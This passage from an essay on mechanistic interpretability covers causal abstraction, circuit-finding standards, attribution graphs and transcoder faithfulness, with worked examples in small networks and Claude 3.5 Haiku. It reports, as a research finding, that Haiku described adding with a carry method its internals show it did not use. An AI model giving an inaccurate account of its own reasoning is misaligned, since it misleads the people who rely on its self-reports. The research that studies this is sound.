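where v is a vector that all 25 neurons share. Each neuron changes the score of z by its activation times −b · ρ(z)b′. Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only rearrange the five vectors, adding up all 25 neurons gives a total that depends only on the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the permutation that leaves everything in place exactly when z = xy. The neurons that would lower the right answer's score most are those whose two terms cancel, so they are inactive.

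This account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper, where the networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the more common representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

To compare the accounts, they asked how much of a network's accuracy they could prove using each one. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network. The program calculates how far the right answer outscores the others in the idealised version, and an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right on that input. Running all 14,400 pairs also proves the accuracy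 of such a small network, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee with less work. The new account has an advantage because its idealised network treats all pairs alike, so the program needs to run it only once.

They applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
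| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4% combines two groups of networks. In 55 of them, the neurons fitted the new account, and the average guarantee was 91.7%. In the rest, the program could guarantee nothing, because either the neurons did not share the vector v or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. A guarantee of 0% does not show that an explanation is false, because the program may have made too pessimistic an assumption about whatever the explanation leaves out. Wu's team accepted that the coset account contains real insights that their test did not capture.

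Wu and colleagues were also cautious about interventions. When they repeated those of Stander's team on a network that could not work in the way the coset account describes, the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak support for it. The descriptions of individual neurons did not distinguish the networks either, since every network they examined fitted both the matrix description and the coset description, including those whose overall computation they could not explain.

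## When a network counts as running an algorithm

The researchers who disagreed about clocks, pizzas and cosets in their networks had no agreed standard for when a network runs a given algorithm. Philosophers had met the same problem earlier, when they asked whether the brain is a computer. They found that nearly everything counts as a computer by the most obvious standard.

### Putnam's rock

*Computation in Context* (2024) calls the obvious standard for running an algorithm the simple mapping account. A system meets this standard if we can sort its physical states into types and pair each type with a state of the algorithm, so that the system moves between types as the algorithm moves between states. A pocket calculator meets it, but everything else might too. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 claim that "every ordinary open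 system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock in the sun. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

We can pair the physical states of a rock with the states of the remainder procedure, which goes from (48, 18) through (18, 12) and (12, 6) to (6, 0). The rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we pair its state at noon with (48, 18), its state a minute later with (18, 12), and so on, the rock passes through the right states in the right order. We can pair the same few minutes with the subtraction procedure, so by this standard the rock runs both. If an algorithm returns to an earlier state, we pair that state with several of the rock's states, such as those at 12:01 and 12:07.

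David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected to artificial states like this last one. He also objected that Putnam's mapping covers only the run that happened, while an algorithm is a rule for all possible runs. For example, the remainder procedure would have gone from (100, 22) to (22, 12), but no state of the rock corresponds to (100, 22), so there is no fact about what the rock would have done next. Mark Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only a weaker claim than Putnam's, about the trace of a single run.

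Covering the other cases isn't enough, though. Suppose a clock counts steps and we set a dial to the starting pair. When the dial is at (48, 18) and the clock is at 2, we call the state (12, 6). When the dial is at (100, 22) and the clock is at 1, we call it (22, 12). This device would go through the right states from any starting pair, but nothing in it finds a remainder, since we found the remainders ourselves when we assigned the states.

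Chalmers therefore described algorithms as combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), in which a state is a list of components rather than a single label. A finite CSA can compute only what an ordinary finite automaton can, as he remarked in a passage that *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes. But it is much harder to implement, because each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. For the remainder procedure, one part must hold a and another must hold b. At each step, the first part must take on the value the second had, and the second must take on the remainder, whatever the two values were. The clock and dial fail this test because neither holds b.

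Chalmers's standard excludes rocks, but Oron Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that even under the stricter theories, one system could implement several complex automata at the same time.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's idea into something researchers can test on a network. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones, and treat the network's activations in the same way. An alignment then assigns a group of activations to each of the algorithm's variables, with a map τ that translates activations into values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

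τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the proposed algorithm determines what the output should be after the patch. Researchers take one group of activations from a run on one input, the source, and patch it into a run on another, the base.

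Suppose the algorithm computes a + b + c by first finding S = a + b and then adding c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 7), S is 9 and the output is 16. If we put the source's S into the base run, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The table shows the same experiment on two networks, each of which outputs the sum of its two hidden neurons.

| | Neurons hold a + b and c | Neurons hold a and b + c |
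|---|---|---|
| Activations on the base input | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Activations on the source input | 9, 7 | 4, 12 |
| Output after swapping the first neuron | 12 | 9 |
| Output after swapping the second neuron | 10 | 13 |
| Output after swapping both | 16 | 16 |

Both networks add correctly, but only the one on the left gives 12. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), swapping the second neuron in the network on the right would also have given 12, by coincidence. Because a single trial could mislead in this way, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct outputs, called interchange intervention accuracy.

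Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a hand-built network, each pair's result can occupy two neurons of its own. In the trained network, researchers found no group of neurons that held these results, but they found the variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with a proposed algorithm and adjusts the rotation until swapping the variables' values between inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

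### Causal abstraction as explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this relation is what "running an algorithm" should mean. On their view, explaining something means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different, and what to change to get another result. An algorithm that abstracts a network can be used to answer all such questions about the algorithm's variables correctly. Their definition lets researchers translate the activations into new coordinates with a reversible map before grouping them, so whether a network counts as running an algorithm depends heavily on which maps are allowed.

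They also use the algorithm to decide what a state represents. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information, and if the state can be wrong. The first two conditions match the distinction between decodable and used information. The third depends on which algorithm we take the network to be running. Suppose a network sometimes treats two different faces as the same and so gives the wrong answer. We can call this a mistake only if we take the network to be running the comparison algorithm imperfectly. We could also say that it perfectly runs a slightly odder algorithm that treats those two faces as the same.

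A variation on the addition example shows how permissive the definition can be. Suppose the two hidden neurons compute a + b + c and a + b − c, and the output copies the first. Half the sum of their activations is a + b, and half the difference is c. The activations are 6 and 0 on the base input, and 16 and 2 on the source input. If we replace the base input's half-sum of 3 with the source's 9 and keep its half-difference of 3, the activations become 12 and 6, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. The same swap works for every pair of inputs. Yet this network adds all three numbers in one step, and its second neuron has no connection to the output.

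Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit of the same kind, which finds the final answer to the comparison task in one step. They accept that such a system implements the step-by-step algorithm in a minimal sense, because the algorithm is a perfect guide to controlling it. But they argue that a claim of this sort can be true without explaining much. We almost always want to understand how a system handles inputs we haven't tried. If a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, we expect the same algorithm to work for arrows, but it will only work if the child's way of processing arrows feeds into it. Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains the network, two questions that researchers often treat as one.

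### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests lead to a single explanation. They distinguished two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its nodes. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the activations for its variables, as DAS does.

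Méloux and his colleagues used very small networks so that they could try every candidate. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

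The same neuron can be read as computing different functions. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5.

For the second strategy, the researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in a network of this depth and tested two of them. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading.

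The larger totals matter less than their size suggests, because two different readings of a neuron can both be true. The neuron that adds its inputs fits both "OR" and "AND", and "the number of inputs that are 1" covers both. The readings also only had to fit the activations that occurred when the circuit ran, so they are closer to labels than to tested claims about a rule. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because they passed intervention tests and belong to two different algorithms.

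When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of alternative explanations fell, though not noticeably further beyond four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which must fit a great many tasks into their neurons, also have fewer alternative explanations. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

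### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux's team searched only for variables held by groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
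- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce, the kind researchers normally test. Under the second assumption, no two inputs have the same activations, so a complicated enough map can compute which input the network received, run the algorithm itself, and store the value of S in its own coordinate. After a swap, the map can compute the algorithm's output and supply activations that lead the network to that output, which exist by the third assumption. The map is running the algorithm, as the list did for the clock and dial. Geiger and colleagues consider this an even stronger argument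 than Putnam's, because the mappings have the structure that Chalmers asked for and also cover inputs the network didn't receive.

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anybody can find them, so Sutter's team tried to learn some. They started with small networks trained to compare two pairs. With rotations, two of the three algorithms they tested were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With nonlinear maps, accuracy for these two was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complicated maps reached over 80% accuracy. The third algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too simple.

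The team then turned to the task with Mary and John, in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. The researchers aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights and between 31 million and 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task at all, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. The largest model learned to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, while a linear map improved at roughly the same time as the model.

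### What would rule out the bad maps?

Most researchers already restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions. This rules out the maps in the theorem, but they then have to assume in advance how a network stores its variables, which is part of what they wanted to discover. The assumption may be reasonable. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, but they know of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model.

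Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of the illusion that Makelov's team reported. A linear map can join a direction that separates inputs by one property to a direction that controls something unrelated in the output, even if the network uses both directions for other purposes and never connects them. The one-step addition network is a simple case, because the swap reads a + b partly from a neuron that doesn't affect the output. The researchers proved that such an invertible linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that under stricter conditions the map can be a rotation.

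They found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. The proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not align this variable with the model. When the researchers also allowed a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well. But within those two coordinates, one direction separated the problems with and without a carry, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. Deleting both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss. Still, they could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition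 would allow.

Another way to exclude bad maps is to test them on new kinds of input. The perfect alignments with Pythia worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when Sutter's team used different names for training and testing. Geiger and colleagues cite more positive evidence from work with linear maps, in which variables that researchers had located helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. Anyone who relies on this test gives up the idea that a network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs settles whether it runs an algorithm. They also have to decide which new inputs belong to the same task, and most tasks that interest us have no precise definition. Moreover, the alignment in Llama worked on additions that the researchers had held back from training.

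Simplicity is an attractive standard because the worst maps are so elaborate. The online post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that by Putnam's method a list of whole numbers could run any Turing machine, if we pair step N with the number N. The pairing just lists the steps of the computation, so the post proposes accepting only maps that are simple compared with the computation. Under this standard, passing the interventions is not enough. Researchers must also decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to do so. The Pythia results suggest that comparing maps by simplicity is still informative, because simpler and simpler maps succeeded as training went on. Simplicity helps less in choosing between explanations of similar size, and Méloux's team asked whether we should really reject a completely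 different circuit because it has one more node.

The remaining option is to stop expecting a single answer. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, built to answer a stated set of questions. Researchers would say in advance which questions matter, what form the explanation may take and how they will measure its errors. This gives up the claim that the network *really* runs one particular algorithm, but it doesn't make all explanations equal. For example, the clock and the pizza both predict most sums, but only the pizza fails on 1 + 7 with a single circle, so questions that include such sums can distinguish them. When several explanations survive, Méloux and colleagues recommend more targeted interventions if the cause is redundant routes to the same output, and narrowing the kinds of explanation allowed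 if the methods permit too many.

For a claim about an algorithm, I'd put most weight on agreement between these checks.

### Scoring and finding circuits

Researchers who start with a circuit face a similar choice of standards. They often measure circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. A low error shows that the circuit is sufficient, but the network might work equally well without it, so some researchers also measure what the excluded parts contribute. The two standards can conflict. In Llama, swapping the carry variable controlled the answer, but deleting the variable had little effect.

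The result also depends on what "removing" a part means. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every input and feeds directly into the output. Setting it to zero changes every answer, so the neuron seems essential. Setting it to its average changes nothing, so it seems irrelevant. Both measurements are correct. Setting the neuron to zero tests whether the network needs the constant 5, while setting it to its average tests whether the neuron carries any information about the input. The paper on dead salmons cites evidence that small choices in experimental design can lead to different circuits, and that circuits often fail on new inputs.

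Even with an agreed standard, finding the best circuit may be impractical. The XOR network has 18 connections, which we can keep or remove in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, so a computer can try them all. The network for handwritten digits has 117,141 connections, and the number of combinations is more than 35,000 digits long. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable for networks of this type. Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, this means no method can solve every case in a reasonable time, even one that avoids trying every combination.

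These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. In practice, researchers usually estimate the effect of each component separately and keep those with the largest effects. This is fast, but it can miss components that can substitute for each other. A circuit found this way may reproduce the behaviour very well, but it is not guaranteed to be the smallest such circuit or the only one.

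## What the connections in a circuit add: graphs of a single prompt

Whether the arrows in a circuit give the transition rule depends on what they stand for. In the absolute-value network, the arrow from the first hidden neuron to the output could stand for the weight, which is always 1, or for the neuron's contribution on one run (its activation times the weight), which is 3 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −2.

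Suppose we draw only the contributions at x = 3. The second hidden neuron is inactive, so the graph is a chain from the input through the first neuron to the output. Every number in this graph is correct, but a network without the second neuron has the same graph, even though it outputs 0 for every negative number. We need the weights or a run on another input to tell the two networks apart.

For language models, researchers mostly draw contributions, because only a small share of features are active on any one text. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the best-known graphs of this kind, called attribution graphs.

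### Building an attribution graph

The method imitates the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP at layer l is therefore

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽¹→ˡ⁾z⁽¹⁾ + W⁽²→ˡ⁾z⁽²⁾ + … + W⁽ˡ→ˡ⁾z⁽ˡ⁾

where z⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the activations of the features at layer k. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of this with one feature. This shortens the graphs. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

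The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token. Replacing a model's MLPs with its transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were very easy to predict.

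A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt they study:

- They measure how far each imitated MLP output is from the real one and add the difference back. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no label and no incoming arrows.
- They fix all the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model's run.
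- They do the same with the divisors in the rescaling steps.

On this prompt, the adjusted replacement has exactly the same output as the original. The effect of one feature on another is also now linear:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature, and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the direct routes from it to the later feature, through the stream and through attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of the contributions it receives, and the feature is active if that sum is above its threshold.

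The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths and discard the weakest nodes and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand. For a prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym, they grouped three features for the word "digital" because only the word's first letter, D, mattered there.

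### From one prompt to many

The formula resembles the one Dunefsky and colleagues used for transcoders, in which the second factor came from the weights alone. This still holds for routes that stay in the residual stream. But a route through an attention head also depends on how strongly the head attended to the earlier position on this prompt, so w(s→t) can change from one text to the next. The error nodes also change between texts. *Circuit Tracing* compares the adjusted replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away, and says the graphs are only "locally valid".

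We could look for connections that hold for every prompt by leaving out attention and reading the remaining strengths from the weights, but interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share the same stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, many were unrelated to games.

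Researchers got more sensible lists of connections by adjusting each weight for how strongly the two features are active together, as in the later study of the two "green" features. But this adjustment ranks some connections highly even though their weights are tiny. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. The alternative is to study a task so narrow that researchers can run every input.

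### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 is such a task, with only 10,000 possible problems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the graph for "calc: 36+59=", which has two main parallel paths.

| | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the numbers | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
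| Lookup features | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Features of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The model needs both paths to get 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. It never has to carry a one. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

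Interventions broadly supported the graph. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. We would expect that last digit if the model had added 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

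Why does the model need lookup features at all? A feature's input is a sum of one term that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, say f(a) + g(b). Now suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so it must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. For any f and g,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect a sum in general in a single step, so the model first detects particular combinations of inputs and then pools them. We couldn't learn this about the operation from the labels.

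Running all 10,000 problems also showed the researchers exactly when each feature is active within this task, and that they had mislabelled some features. From examples in ordinary text, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected sums ending in 5. The weights made sense here too, since features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. This part of the graph therefore holds for far more than one prompt.

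The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. In a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9" and also feed later features that use the 9 in the multiplication.

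The graph has no further steps between "6 plus 9" and "ends in 5". Like most people, the model has memorised the table for adding single digits. A table is a valid transition rule, and there may be no underlying procedure to find. But the graph doesn't explain how the model determines that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add.

### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of four open models, used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic problems like 226 − 68. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance with all other components set to their average activations. About 200 neurons in each of these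 MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score a little. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

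They then removed all the neurons of each type in turn. Accuracy on problems to which that type's rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The remaining accuracy is unsurprising if several rules support each answer. The model's mistakes fit this explanation less neatly. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

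In the paper's title, "algorithm" means a method that works for all numbers, such as adding column by column. By Gurevich's broader definition, the bag of heuristics is also an algorithm, because each neuron adds to the scores of some answers and the answer with the highest score becomes the output. But this rule explains little without the list of neurons, so it is more useful to ask whether a shorter description could replace the list. The same question applies to Othello-GPT's many rules about the board.

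The heuristics seem more ordered than "bag" suggests. In Haiku they form stages, and *Circuit Tracing* calls this arrangement a "graph of heuristics". The paper also discusses work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found directions in language models that track a number's size and its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' performance, as if they ran a clock for each modulus and combined the results. Haiku's two paths look like a coarse and a fine version of this method. Other features don't fit the method, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

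Two features of the 2024 study may also have made the mechanism look more like a bag of rules. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories. Llama3-8B also receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't easily add digit by digit. Models that receive digits separately might add differently.

### How much do the graphs cover?

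Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the addition prompt. Even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Error nodes are one reason. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's importance. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, the two figures were 78% and 37%. The problem is worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell why the model refused.

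A graph also leaves out inactive features, like the second hidden neuron at x = 3. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about somebody well known. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know about these features, which are inactive on that prompt. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

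Features can be too narrow as well. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand works around this for a single prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Researchers can test the graphs' predictions on the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers, so a graph is more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

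### Right answers by the wrong method

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder that matches a layer's outputs but computes them by a different method. Olah argues that the transcoder's method can't differ too much from the model's, because a transcoder has to match the model again after every layer. He points out that two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still use the wrong method within a layer.

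Olah's example uses a layer that computes the absolute values of many inputs separately. Normally, a transcoder trained on this layer finds the right features, two for each input. Olah then made one data point, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to this point and produced the whole output at once. The layer has no separate computation for that point, but the transcoder incurs a smaller penalty for one active feature than for three.

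A simplified version of the feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, while the usual features for those inputs stay inactive near the repeated point.

| First three inputs | Real layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The outputs agree at the repeated point, but a small change to the first input shows that the transcoder has tied the three together. Olah therefore tried training it to match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, as well as the outputs themselves. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. He calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

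Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a computation in more ways than ordinary transcoders, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested one on a small network that evaluates a logical formula by a known method. The transcoder represented the network's multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs. The usual penalty encourages this, since it increases little when a feature that is already active also writes to later layers. The paper also found cases in real language models where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders implied very different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

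The shorter paths in cross-layer graphs make them easier to read but may leave out steps the model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. The cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. If the model does use the mutual strengthening, the graph omits it. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such substitutes for the model's own components among the field's open problems.

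### Explaining where attention goes

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another part of the rule out of the graph. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before a head turns its scores into proportions, its score for looking from position q to position k is

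score = x_q · (W x_k)

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix of the head's weights. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs. A feature with activation a_i and direction v_i at q and a feature with activation a_j and direction v_j at k together contribute a_i a_j (v_i · W v_j). Listing the largest contributions shows which pairs of features drew the head to that position.

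In the heads that copied "Sally", two kinds of interaction stood out, one favouring names in general and the other names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention computation, the model predicted generic names for aunts. Other heads had earlier passed "Aunt" on to "Sally". In the textbook induction circuit, such a head just attends to the previous position, but these heads also attended from first names to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

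The method also helped explain the answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph led from the letter B to the answer B. The new graph showed attention heads responding to features that mark a correct answer, which were active on "1945". The researchers confirmed this by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one.

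The method still leaves out part of the rule. A head divides its attention among positions, so it may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low, and the method doesn't identify which low scores mattered. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, the steps through the MLPs were no longer linear and may hold even less well for other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a later tool that shows how one head behaves across a large collection of text, rather than on a single prompt.

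### Where to break a line

In many text files, each line breaks before it exceeds a fixed width. To continue such a file, a model must predict when the next word won't fit, but its input is a sequence of tokens that doesn't include line lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The model counts the characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of the tokens. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, and each feature covers one stretch of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular place. Labeling a feature "about 35 characters" would be correct, but a list of such features would look like another bag of heuristics.

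The rule becomes visible when we consider the whole curve. Attention heads twist it to compare the count with the width of the line. We can see why this works in a simplified version where both numbers are on a circle, with the count c at angle cθ and the width w at angle wθ. If a head turns the count by another 5θ, its score is

cos((c + 5 − w)θ)

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. This is true at 35 characters in a line of 40 and at 75 in a line of 80, so a single turn does the work of a table with an entry for every pair. Heads with different turns could detect other distances.

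The last step compares the space left with the length of the next word. If five characters are left and the next word has seven, the model should start a new line. The model represents these two estimates in perpendicular directions, so we can picture them as the axes of a graph. The points where the word is too long lie on one side of a straight line, so a weighted sum of the two estimates can separate them from the rest.

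This account describes both the states and the operations on them, and it covers a whole range of counts and widths. The researchers supported it with interventions and found strings of characters that disrupt the count. The account is also a reason to re-examine the addition features, since some of them may likewise be pieces of a curve that the model transforms as a whole. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same model because Claude's weights aren't public, but *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) provides code to search for the same curve in models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

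## Population states and their dynamics in neuroscience

Neuroscientists described curves and rings in brain activity long before anyone found them in language models. They have disagreed for decades about what such descriptions explain. One side looks for explanations in what single neurons do and how they connect, and the other in how the activity of a whole population changes.

### Sherrington and Hopfield

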